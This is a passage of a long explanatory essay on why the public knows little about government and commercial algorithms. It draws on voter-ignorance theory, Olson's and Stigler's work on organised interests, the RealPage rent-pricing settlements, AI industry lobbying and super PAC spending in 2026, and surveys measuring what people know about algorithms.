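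An expressive voter still has a reason to learn about politics, since supporting a side is more fun when she knows the people involved. She may also want to stand up for disabled claimants, and so look into which party would help them. But if she picks a party that wouldn't, she gets the same satisfaction as long as she never finds out.

Some apparent differences in knowledge also come from people expressing support for their party. Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether the economy improved under a particular president. In experiments that John Bullock and colleagues published in 2015, small payments for answering correctly or saying "don't know" sharply reduced the gap.

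### Partisan identity

The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks that loyalty to a group affects how people read evidence, as well as what they say about it. In what he calls identity-protective reasoning, people handle information in ways that let them keep the beliefs that mark them as members of their group. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she could lose friends if they don't share it.

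In Dan Kahan's best-known experiment, first circulated in 2013, 1,111 Americans had to draw a conclusion from four numbers. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among patients who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 per cent of the users improved, against 84 per cent of the others, but the large number of users who got better can mislead people into thinking the cream worked. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They did better when the right answer suited their politics, and this gap was widest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their own side.

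Later work supports only part of this. In a 2023 study by Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand, a large probability sample of Americans read such tables on five contentious issues. Participants were again more accurate when the result suited their politics, but those who were better with numbers were more accurate whether it suited them or not. Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook had argued in 2020 that many experiments of this kind can't separate political loyalty from prior belief. Someone who has read a lot about gun control may doubt a surprising table because it conflicts with what they have read. In the 2023 data, however, the political effect remained after the researchers accounted for prior beliefs.

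The disagreement matters for public education. If Kahan's stronger claim were right, teaching people statistics could deepen a partisan quarrel over a fraud model. The later evidence suggests that such teaching should help people on both sides read the model's error rates correctly, although each side would still be more careful with figures it disliked.

### Duty and curiosity

Hersh's father used to watch cable news in bed after a day of newspapers and radio. When Hersh asked why, his father said it was "our duty to be informed". Hersh decided his father just liked politics. Researchers have trouble telling the two motives apart in surveys because duty is the more respectable answer. In a paper setting out his theory, Hersh treats hobbyism as a motive distinct from both civic duty and self-interest.

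A sense of duty can make people read things they don't enjoy, but it rarely guides their choice of what to read. Someone who feels obliged to "keep up" can meet that obligation by reading the evening headlines and never hear about the software a benefits agency uses.

Curiosity is a more promising motive. In 2017, Kahan and colleagues found that people who were more curious about science were more willing to read surprising evidence that went against their politics. A curious person might well read a risk model's documentation if something about the model already seemed odd to her.

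### Pleasing beliefs and unwelcome knowledge

People can also hold on to false beliefs because they enjoy them. Caplan calls this rational irrationality. When a false belief is pleasant and does the believer almost no harm, she has little reason to examine it. A restaurant owner who wrongly believes that foreigners can't cook loses good staff, but a voter with the same prejudice loses almost nothing by voting on it. Suppose it leads her to back a candidate whose victory would cost her 1,000 dollars. If her vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, her expected cost is 0.0017 cents. If the candidate wins and costs each of 340 million people as much, the total is 340 billion dollars.

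This is how Caplan explains why voters' errors lean towards what they like to believe, and why voters are so sure of them. He assumes only that people think harder when being wrong would harm them more, not that they calculate the harm. The effect of Bullock's payments is consistent with this, although the respondents may simply not have meant their original answers. The theory is weakened by the fact that almost any common error can be described as pleasant after the fact. For example, some people may like to think that a computer treats everyone alike, and others that it works against them.

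The philosopher Daniel Williams (2020), in *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics*, examines how people avoid knowledge that would have bad consequences for them, even when it is easy to get. He calls this motivated ignorance. For example, many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free, accurate and anonymous test. Some reasons for avoiding knowledge are personal, as when a husband avoids finding out about an affair because he would then have to leave. Others are social. People involved in the Watergate scandal avoided knowledge that would have made them accountable, and a voter may avoid facts that threaten a belief her friends treat as a sign of belonging to their group.

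Such ignorance can be rational in the narrow sense of serving a person's own ends. A voter who learns that her party's new software delays payments to honest claimants can do very little about it, but she then has to defend the party at dinner knowing about the delays. An agency head may prefer not to commission a study of wrongful flags for a similar but stronger reason.

Downs's voter would learn if it took no time or effort, but Williams's voter would still choose not to. Instant explanations from an AI assistant therefore remove only the obstacle Downs describes. Most of the public probably don't know that the DWP's advances model exists (radical ignorance), so motivated ignorance of it is more likely among the department's managers.

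### What these motives lead people to learn

Hersh's stories from Massachusetts suggest that presidential politics holds a hobbyist's attention. In 2008, voters there turned out in large numbers for Barack Obama, though he was never going to lose the state. Fourteen months later, turnout fell steeply, especially in Democratic areas, in a close Senate race that would decide whether Democrats kept the sixtieth seat they needed to overcome a filibuster. The student Democrats at Hersh's university never got more than seven people into a car to canvass in New Hampshire in 2018, but when the trip was to meet the presidential candidate Pete Buttigieg, they couldn't find enough cars. Turnout drops in special elections for many reasons, and the canvassing story is an anecdote, but both fit his complaint that people find state and local government boring compared with a president's tweets.

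Software documentation is even duller. The official record of the advances model contains no contest or personalities, and nothing to tie it to a partisan side. Rules on buying software are just as dull, though they can determine whether an agency may inspect a vendor's model. Such systems become interesting when they turn into scandals, as Robodebt did after people had already received the debts.

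A few hobbyists do find things out. In 2012 Eliot Higgins, an office worker in Leicester with no military training, started a blog identifying weapons in online videos of the Syrian war. Early the next year he noticed that rebels had arms from the former Yugoslavia. The New York Times followed up and reported that Saudi Arabia had paid for a large purchase of weapons from Croatia. Higgins later founded the investigative group Bellingcat.

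Huy Duong, an English father, did something similar with an algorithm. After school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, adjusted teachers' A-level grades with a formula that relied on each school's past results. Duong, whose son was waiting for his grades, worked out from published figures that the formula would lower about 39 per cent of teachers' grades. The Guardian reported his estimate a week before results day, and the actual figure was 39.1 per cent. The government dropped the formula four days after results day, under pressure from protests. Duong had a private stake, and his warning didn't stop Ofqual from issuing the grades, but he showed that an outsider could predict what the system would do.

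One amateur's scrutiny can matter even though one vote almost never does, because a person who publishes a finding can inform everybody. A country needs only a few such people per system, provided they have evidence to work with. Higgins had videos and Duong had official statistics, but nobody could have done the same with the DWP's classified data on nationality.

### Politics in conversations with chatbots

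People who follow politics as a hobby may be moving some of that activity to chatbots, which will discuss politics at any hour and tend to agree with their users. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. Zu used language models to classify the users' messages, but not the chatbots' replies, by subject and purpose. A conversation counted as political if any of the user's messages dealt with public power or government, which included questions about how a benefit works as well as questions about elections.

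By this measure, 3.9 per cent of the conversations were political. The share varied with the source:

| Collection | How the conversations became public | Conversations | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users of a public ChatGPT service agreed to their release | 3,176,122 | 3.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat | People tried out and compared models on a public site | 991,075 | 3.9% |
| ShareChat | Users published them through share links | 129,337 | 18.7% |

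Most political messages were practical. Of the 248,935 that the models classified by purpose, 64.7 per cent asked for information, 13.0 per cent for help with writing, and 11.8 per cent for a document to be summarised, translated or otherwise processed, a total of 89.5 per cent. Opinion and argument accounted for 9.4 per cent. In WildChat, about 18.7 per cent of political conversations concerned government services and only 4.8 per cent concerned elections, nearly the reverse of what one would expect from Hersh's hobbyists.

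Zu compared WildChat conversations from shortly before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Among American users, the share of political conversations in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points after the call, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. The positions were also more extreme, and their emotional intensity rose by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 3. Outside the United States, politics came up slightly more often, but users did not become measurably more opinionated or emotional. The American jump in opinion was just as large in political conversations about subjects other than the election. The jump is not tied exactly to the call, since Zu still finds an effect with the cutoff set six hours earlier, perhaps because people were already watching the returns.

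Zu concludes that chatbots work more as practical intermediaries than as a public square. That seems right for these conversations, but it doesn't rule out hobbyism. Hersh's hobbyists mostly consume news, and a request for the latest on a Senate scandal would be classed as seeking information, as would a claimant's question about an appeal. The categories cover what users asked for but not why, and human coders agreed with the model's choice of category only 64 per cent of the time.

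The samples also can't show whether people who follow politics as a hobby have moved to chatbots. They cover only people who chose an unusual service or chose to publish their conversations, and they don't show whether someone used a chatbot instead of watching cable news or in addition to it. Finding out would require records of the same people's news habits and chatbot use over time. In ShareChat, opinion and argument made up 25.0 per cent of political messages, far more than in the whole collection, which hints that people cheer for their side mainly when they have an audience.

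### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

Partisan identity can shape what people learn about AI only if the parties' supporters see it differently. In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. On trust, however, the two sides have changed places since 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. The Rutgers survey was conducted online with a nonprobability sample.

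| | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |
| Confidence in AI to act in the public interest (Rutgers) | 56% | 44% | 45% | 56% |

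A new president took office in between, so people may be judging whoever is in charge more than the technology. Opinions of companies have also split by party. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and Axios (2026) reports that the gap is now 12 points.

The size of the partisan gap on AI itself depends on the question. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) calls AI "relatively nonpartisan", because about 85 per cent of Democrats and 84 per cent of Republicans consider it at least somewhat risky for society. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and only 29 per cent of Republicans call the risks very serious. Combining "somewhat" and "very" would hide such a difference. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of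 Republicans said AI was moving too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a wider gap, 76 per cent against 54, in a September poll by a different pollster.

Supporters of the two parties are closer on what to do about AI. Rutgers found that 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans want strict regulation, and Labow reports that similar shares of each want the government to make human control of AI a priority. The gap is wide on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, but Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of both parties think it has, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans.

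Neither party has become closely identified with AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters trust Republicans slightly more to handle the issue, while Labow's figures show the parties practically level, with 39 per cent of adults trusting neither. If the parties take opposite sides, more people will hear about government software, because political hobbyists follow party fights. Many of them will then judge a fraud-detection model by which party introduced it.

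## Why organised interests learn what the public does not

A company that sells fraud-detection software to a benefits agency studies the agency's rules whichever party is in power, because its income depends on them. The taxpayers and claimants who lose money from a bad rule far outnumber the company's staff and may together have more at stake, but most of them have never heard of the rule. The company has a concentrated interest, meaning a large stake held by a few people or firms, while the public has a diffuse interest, which is small for each of many people.

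### Why small groups organise first

The economist Mancur Olson, in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, extended Downs's reasoning about voters to any benefit that a group shares. Suppose a group would gain G in total if someone did a certain piece of work, the work costs K, and one member would receive a fraction f of the gain. That member will do the work alone only if

f × G > K

If even one member's share of the benefit is large enough to justify acting alone, the group gets at least some of what it wants. In a very large group, which Olson called a latent group, no member's share is nearly that large, and nobody notices whether any one person has contributed.

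Suppose a rule on government software moves 500 million dollars from 100 million people to five firms. Each person loses 5 dollars and each firm gains 100 million. It costs a million dollars to study how the software works and which clause in the rule matters. A firm should pay for the study if doing so raises its chance of getting the rule by more than one percentage point. A citizen shouldn't, even if the study were certain to stop the rule, because she would spend a million dollars to save 5 dollars.

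The study would be a bargain for the public at one cent per person, but someone would have to collect the money. A campaign that asked for 5 dollars a head would need 200,000 donors, or one person in 500, and each of them could keep the money and hope that the others paid.

Olson thought that large groups organise mainly by offering members something they can't get without joining. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and the association could use their dues for lobbying. A tenants' union can similarly attract members with legal advice and spend part of their dues on finding out how landlords set rents. Some diffuse interests come to have researchers and lobbyists this way, but their knowledge then depends on whether anyone has a useful service to sell them.

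### Who gets the rules they want

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and that it mostly benefits them. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or help to fix prices. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and money. The voters who pay for this have to judge a government on everything at once, so they rarely learn about any one industry's rules. Stigler found that the weight limits American states set for lorries in the early 1930s tended to be tighter where few farms owned lorries and where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced more competition from lorries.

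If Stigler was right, a company that asks for strict AI rules may be hoping for a licence that smaller rivals can't afford. It may also sincerely want the rules, and the request looks the same either way.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that this described only some regulation. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) he sorted policies by who gains and who pays:

| | A few parties pay | Many people pay a little |
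|---|---|---|
| **A few parties gain** | Interest-group politics: both sides organise, as unions and employers do over labour law | Client politics: the winners organise and hardly anyone opposes them, as with farm price supports |
| **Many people gain a little** | Entrepreneurial politics: the losers organise, and the policy needs a champion, as car safety did in the 1960s | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise, as with state pensions |

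The $500 million rule is a case of client politics. A law requiring agencies to test their fraud models for bias would usually be a case of entrepreneurial politics, because vendors and agencies would have to do the work while the benefits would be spread across everyone who might one day file a claim.

Wilson was writing about costs and benefits as people perceive them. By his table, claimants whose rent money is late because of mistaken flags should organise, since each has a large stake. But those who don't know that software was involved don't know that they belong to a group, so the software's costs have almost no political effect even though they are concentrated.

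### Elections between groups with opposed interests

A small group with much at stake can even outvote a larger one. Heese (2020), in *Voter Attention and Distributive Politics*, models a vote on a reform that will help one group and hurt another, when nobody knows at first which group will gain. Suppose 60 per cent of voters have little at stake and 40 per cent have a lot, and only the 40 per cent think it worth the effort to find out which group will gain. They all vote for the option that helps them. The majority don't know which option helps them and split evenly, so half of them vote against their own interests, and the minority's option wins with 70 per cent of the vote. In this model, the difference in stakes causes the difference in knowledge. Althaus described a similar effect of uneven knowledge on opinion polls.

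In *Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests*, Heese (2022) models voters who choose how accurate their information is. One example has 31 voters, with a third of them in the minority on average. The table gives the chance that the majority gets what it wants.

| Stake of a minority voter, compared with a majority voter | Majority wins, costlier information (x²/2) | Majority wins, cheaper information (x³/3) |
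|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 94% |
| The same | 65% | 86% |
| Twice as large | 50% | 77% |
| Three times | 35% | 75% |
| Four times | 21% | 75% |

As in Martinelli's model, x is how far a voter's accuracy exceeds one half. When information is harder to acquire, voters improve their accuracy in proportion to their stakes, so a group half the size of its rival matches it when its members have twice as much to gain or lose. When information is easier to acquire, the majority's chance stops falling at 75 per cent, presumably because the minority voters already know everything there is to know.

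To win a vote, the smaller group must put enough extra effort into learning to make up for its smaller numbers. Its members will make that effort if they have more at stake or can learn more easily, and the effort is more effective if they already agree with each other. Their opponents must also be unsure which option is better for them, because a majority that knows its own interest votes for it. The first bits of information must also take almost no effort to get, as Martinelli found. But if all information takes almost no effort to get, everyone is well informed and the majority wins.

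Even when these conditions hold, the better-informed group may still lose. Heese finds three equilibria in a large election, which differ in how much voters learn. In the one with the most learning, the group that learns more wins. In the one with the least, voters' prior beliefs decide the result. In the third, the result depends on both.

An informed minority's victory can be good. If a reform slightly helps 51 per cent of people and badly hurts the other 49 per cent, most of us would want the 49 per cent to win, but they would lose a simple majority vote if everyone were fully informed. Claimants whom a fraud model wrongly flags could be such a minority, but although they have a lot at stake, they also find it hard to become informed.

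The model explains little about the five firms, which have no votes. It fits landlords and tenants or dentists and patients better, but it still assumes that voters respond to tiny chances of deciding an election. Heese also points out another weakness, which is that a third party can change the result by choosing which voters to inform. A firm could exploit this without deceiving anybody, by advertising true facts to the people who will like them.

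### RealPage and the price of rent

In a market, a well-informed side can benefit from what it knows without winning an election. RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says that two of the three products RealPage sold to landlords, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and forecasts of how full their buildings would be. Much of this data came directly from the programs landlords used to collect rent and manage leases. In AI Revenue Management, one model predicted whether a prospective tenant would apply for a flat, and others predicted whether a current tenant would renew.

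The department also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents above what competition would have produced. Landlords who used the software met at RealPage events, where, according to the department, they discussed pricing strategies and trends based on confidential data.

A tenant saw the rent in an advertisement or a renewal letter and could compare it with asking rents in nearby buildings. Shoppers usually protect themselves this way, without understanding a seller's costs. But if the other buildings used the same software, the comparison would only have reassured her that the rent was normal. She couldn't see the leases her neighbours had signed. RealPage's customers could benefit from that information without looking at it, and a property manager didn't need to understand the models as long as the recommendations made money.

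ProPublica reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting RealPage's software and raised them by more than 25 per cent within 11 months. That figure alone does not show what the rents would have been without the software. A lawyer for RealPage said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that anticompetitive pricing through such software cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of 70 dollars a month, and 3.8 billion dollars in total in 2023. The estimate comes from a model of the market, and RealPage would dispute it. If it is right, the average tenant was losing 840 dollars a year, far more than the 5 dollars in the earlier example. Tenants in a building of 300 flats would together have lost 252,000 dollars a year, enough to pay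 for a substantial investigation if they had known there was anything to investigate.

Tenants learned from journalists how RealPage was helping landlords decide rents. ProPublica published its investigation in October 2022, and legal experts told its reporters that the arrangement could lead to cartel-like behaviour. Dozens of tenants then sued. By early 2023, RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators faced class actions (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords the following January, and at least ten state attorneys general joined the case.

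Class actions can overcome Olson's collective action problem. Lawyers who expect a share of any money the tenants recover have a concentrated interest in learning what happened to millions of people, none of whom could have afforded to investigate alone.

The federal case against RealPage ended in a settlement without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. A judge approved it in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least a year old and don't come from active leases. Any limits on price changes must apply equally to rises and falls, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. The company said it had already made or planned the changes to its software. Morris,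 Manning & Martin, a law firm that writes for property owners, told landlords in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that they could carry on mostly as usual.

Some landlords paid more than RealPage did. LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million, as MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports. Brown (2026), in *D.C. Landlords to Pay $9.3 Million to Settle Rent-Price Collusion Case*, describes a settlement between Washington, D.C. and two other landlords. The largest sum came from the tenants' class actions, in which a court approved settlements worth about $360 million in October 2026 with dozens of owners and managers, who all deny wrongdoing. RealPage has argued that its federal deal ends the states' claims against it, which the states dispute, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

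The $360 million in settlement money is less than a tenth of the estimated cost to tenants in 2023 alone. The White House figures imply about 4.5 million affected flats, so the money comes to about $80 per flat, before legal fees, for a seven-year period. Tenants have to claim their share by 29 January 2027, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Those who never hear about the case will get nothing, and unless they opted out by September, they have also given up their right to sue the settling landlords over the same claims.

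### Paying to understand and paying to influence

Landlords licensed RealPage's software to get better prices, whereas a company hires a lobbyist to change or keep a rule. Not every dollar of lobbying is evidence of superior knowledge. An AI developer already understands its product from having built it, so it has, at almost no extra effort or expense, knowledge that an outsider would have to acquire from scratch.

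Lobbying disclosures don't clearly separate spending on study from spending on persuasion. American law counts research and preparation as lobbying if they are done to support contact with officials, so the totals include some study. They leave out what a company learned in the ordinary course of business.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older companies still spend more. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. According to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the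 Financial Times, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, close to their usual amounts, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million.

In October 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's lobbying spending in Europe at 151 million euros a year, up from 113 million two years earlier. The figures come from the EU's transparency register and cover the whole digital industry, not just AI.

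These are small sums for the companies involved. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. A rule that changed either company's value by a hundredth of 1 per cent would be worth about $100 million, more than two and a half times what the three AI companies had spent on federal lobbying in nearly three years. Political scientists have puzzled for decades over why companies spend so little when so much is at stake. One possible reason is that extra money stops helping fairly soon, because officials lack someone who can explain the subject.

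Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by providing information and labour. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to a count cited by the Project On Government Oversight. No congressional office can study all of them properly, so a company that sends a clear two-page briefing may help the office while also choosing which facts it sees.

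### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Campaign spending is almost purely an attempt to influence. In the United States, much of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms. By late September, the industry's companies and leading figures had given over $180 million to affiliated super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center. The larger figure measures donations, some of which the groups had not spent on these seats.

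The donors disagreed about how to regulate AI. The Leading the Future network, whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go towards elections. The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York State's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

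Shortly before the general election, Sledge found that the networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

One can't judge this kind of spending by counting winners. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups took as a model. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White also observes that much of such groups' power comes from politicians' fear of them, so the money can influence a legislator who never faces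 an attack advertisement. The 2026 results have probably reduced that fear.

On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, the opposite of what one would expect from Olson's logic when a diffuse public faces some of the richest companies in the world. But a data centre is a large, visible building, and the people near it worry about their electricity bills and water. They can oppose it without understanding what the computers inside do. Software that scores benefit claims or sets rents is not visible in this way, and most voters asked to decide on it would first have to be told that it exists.

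### When diffuse interests win

Gunnar Trumbull, a political scientist, argues in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that diffuse interests, such as consumers and patients, win far more often than Olson's theory suggests. An industry that lobbies alone looks selfish, so it does better with allies who can plausibly speak for the public. Officials also want to be seen protecting ordinary people. Trumbull describes coalitions of activists, officials and sometimes companies that win by presenting a policy as good for everyone, without enrolling millions of consumers as members.

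Wilson's explanation relies more on individuals, specifically policy entrepreneurs, who take up a cause for the public's benefit and get reputation, office or satisfaction in return. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. In the RealPage case, reporters and state attorneys general took on this role, and San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis moved to bar landlords from using similar algorithms.

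So the public sometimes wins without learning much. Most tenants who will get money from the settlements never studied the software but relied on a few people who did. It is hard to know how often such people turn up, because cases that nobody exposed aren't on record. ProPublica published its findings only in 2022, four years after the start of the period the settlements cover. Entrepreneurs also have reason to prefer harms that make a good story, and an extra $70 a month in rent makes a better story than a three-week delay to a £570 advance.

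### Who gains from cheaper analysis

AI could help diffuse interests by making research cheaper. Suppose it cuts the cost of the million-dollar study to 10,000 dollars. A citizen with 5 dollars at stake still won't buy it, but a campaign that collects 5 dollars from each donor now needs 2,000 donors instead of 200,000. The firms learn nothing new, since any of them would have bought the study at the old price, so small organisations should catch up on knowledge. But the firms also save 990,000 dollars, which they can spend on lobbyists.

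People with little money do use the tools. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that by late 2024 language models had helped to write about 18 per cent of the text in American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Use was slightly higher in areas with lower levels of education. Companies used them too, for up to an estimated 24 per cent of the text in their press releases. But a complaint about one's own bank account is a private matter, like the claimant's appeal in the earlier example, and doesn't show that people use AI to study rules that affect everybody.

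In the clearest recent case from rule-making, the outcome favoured an organised interest. In June 2025 Southern California's air-quality regulator rejected rules to phase out gas water heaters and furnaces, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a political consultant had run the comment campaign through CiviClick, which sells AI-powered tools for contacting officials. When the regulator's staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they knew nothing about the comments. We don't know whether the comments changed the result, because the board had other reasons to hesitate.

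Mass comments were cheap before language models. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a federal regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them. One college student with simple software sent another 7.7 million on the opposite side. He spent almost nothing and roughly matched the industry's campaign, but only in volume.

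Finding something out is harder to automate when one side holds the records. If a tenants' union has a thousand leases, an AI model can read them in an afternoon, but until the lawsuits no outsider had access to the data that RealPage's customers shared. Once everyone can produce thousands of letters, officials will probably pay less attention to how many arrive. A small group would do better to use AI to look for patterns in leases, appeal decisions or public spending records, because a finding that others can check is useful even if only one person sends it.

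## Measuring what the public knows about algorithmic decisions

Tenants learned about RealPage's software from journalists, and most claimants have probably never heard of the DWP's advances model. These two cases don't show how much people in general know about such systems. Researchers have been trying to measure that for more than a decade, at first by asking about social media and search engines and later about public services. Their results range from almost universal awareness to widespread ignorance, partly because their questions differ so much.

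### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask people whether they have heard of something. This works well for a specific and little-known use of AI. It no longer shows who knows more about AI in general, because nearly everyone says yes. In the third wave of the British government's tracker survey, 95 per cent of people had heard of AI, up from 89 per cent a year earlier (Government Transformation, *CDEI says public have mixed feelings about data and AI*). The next wave, with over 5,000 respondents, found "universal awareness" (Trendall, 2024, *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*).

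Researchers can also ask people to rate their own understanding. In a German survey by reframe[Tech], 60 per cent said they had a rough or fairly sound understanding of algorithms. Such ratings measure confidence as much as knowledge, and people tend to overrate how well they understand something until they have to explain it.

In December 2022, Pew Research Center gave about 11,000 Americans six multiple-choice questions on where they might encounter AI in daily life. About two-thirds knew that fitness trackers use it, only half knew that email programs use it to filter spam, and 30 per cent got all six right. But someone could answer all six correctly without knowing that software may check a benefit claim or recommend how much rent to charge.

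The hardest test to run is a task in which the researcher describes a case and asks people what the system will do with it or whether its result is wrong. For example, the researcher could show people a Robodebt letter that includes the calculation, along with the recipient's payslips, and ask whether she owes the money. Some people would spot the error even if they had never heard the word "algorithm".

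Predicting what a system will do and noticing its mistakes are different skills. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, about 3,800 people worked with a model that estimated the prices of New York flats. People were better at predicting the model's estimates when they could see its formula and it had only two inputs. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing when the model had badly mispriced an unusual flat, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. A good score on a prediction test therefore doesn't show that someone could contest a decision.

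### Correcting for guesses and boasts

Guessing inflates the score on any quiz, and most of all on a true-or-false quiz. Suppose a woman knows four answers out of ten and tosses a coin for the other six. On average she gets three of those right, so she scores seven. Someone who knows nothing scores five. The usual correction is

answers known = right − wrong / (m − 1)

where m is the number of options per question. With two options, her corrected score is 7 − 3 = 4. Guessing also hides differences between people. Someone who knows eight answers scores nine on average, only two points more than the woman who knows four.

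The correction assumes that people who don't know an answer choose at random, which may not be true. *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context* (Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese, 2021) reports a 2019 survey that asked 2,106 people in the Netherlands whether five statements about algorithms in the media were true or false. All five were false. The table applies the correction to the survey results, so the last three columns estimate the percentage of people who knew the answer.

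| Statement | Right | Corrected, everyone | Corrected, low education | Corrected, high education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms work without human influence | 46% | −7 | −26 | 11 |
| They are always neutral and free of bias | 47% | −6 | −35 | 38 |
| They can solve every problem in society | 56% | 13 | −18 | 57 |
| They reason as critically as humans | 46% | −8 | −30 | 22 |
| They will replace human workers in the media | 36% | −28 | −41 | −7 |

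The negative figures mean that people either believed the statements or tended to answer "true" when unsure, rather than guessing at random. Because every statement was false, a person who knew nothing could get full marks by always answering "false" or get none right by always answering "true". The spread of scores suggests that some people did give the same answer throughout. The number of wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.75, compared with about 1.12 expected from random guessing. Real differences in knowledge would also widen the spread, and these data can't separate the two explanations. A mixture of true and false statements would have helped to separate them.

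The answer key is also open to dispute. The last statement is a forecast, so people marked wrong on it in 2019 may turn out to have been right. Zarouali and colleagues acknowledged that some of the statements they classed as misconceptions might not remain misconceptions.

People sometimes exaggerate what they know, so psychologists detect this by including invented items in their questionnaires. Delroy Paulhus and colleagues made this method well known in 2003 with a questionnaire in which one item in five was invented. Suppose 18 per cent of people say they have heard of software that assesses benefit claims, and 5 per cent say they have heard of an invented system. If people who haven't heard of the real software falsely claim to have done so at the same 5 per cent rate, the true figure is (18 − 5) / (100 − 5), or about 14 per cent.

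John Jerrim and colleagues reported in 2019 that among 40,000 fifteen-year-olds in nine English-speaking countries, boys, and teenagers from better-off families, were more likely to claim they knew mathematical concepts that did not exist. If adults do the same, self-reports will exaggerate what men and educated people know about algorithms more than what others know.

### From one Facebook feed to whole countries

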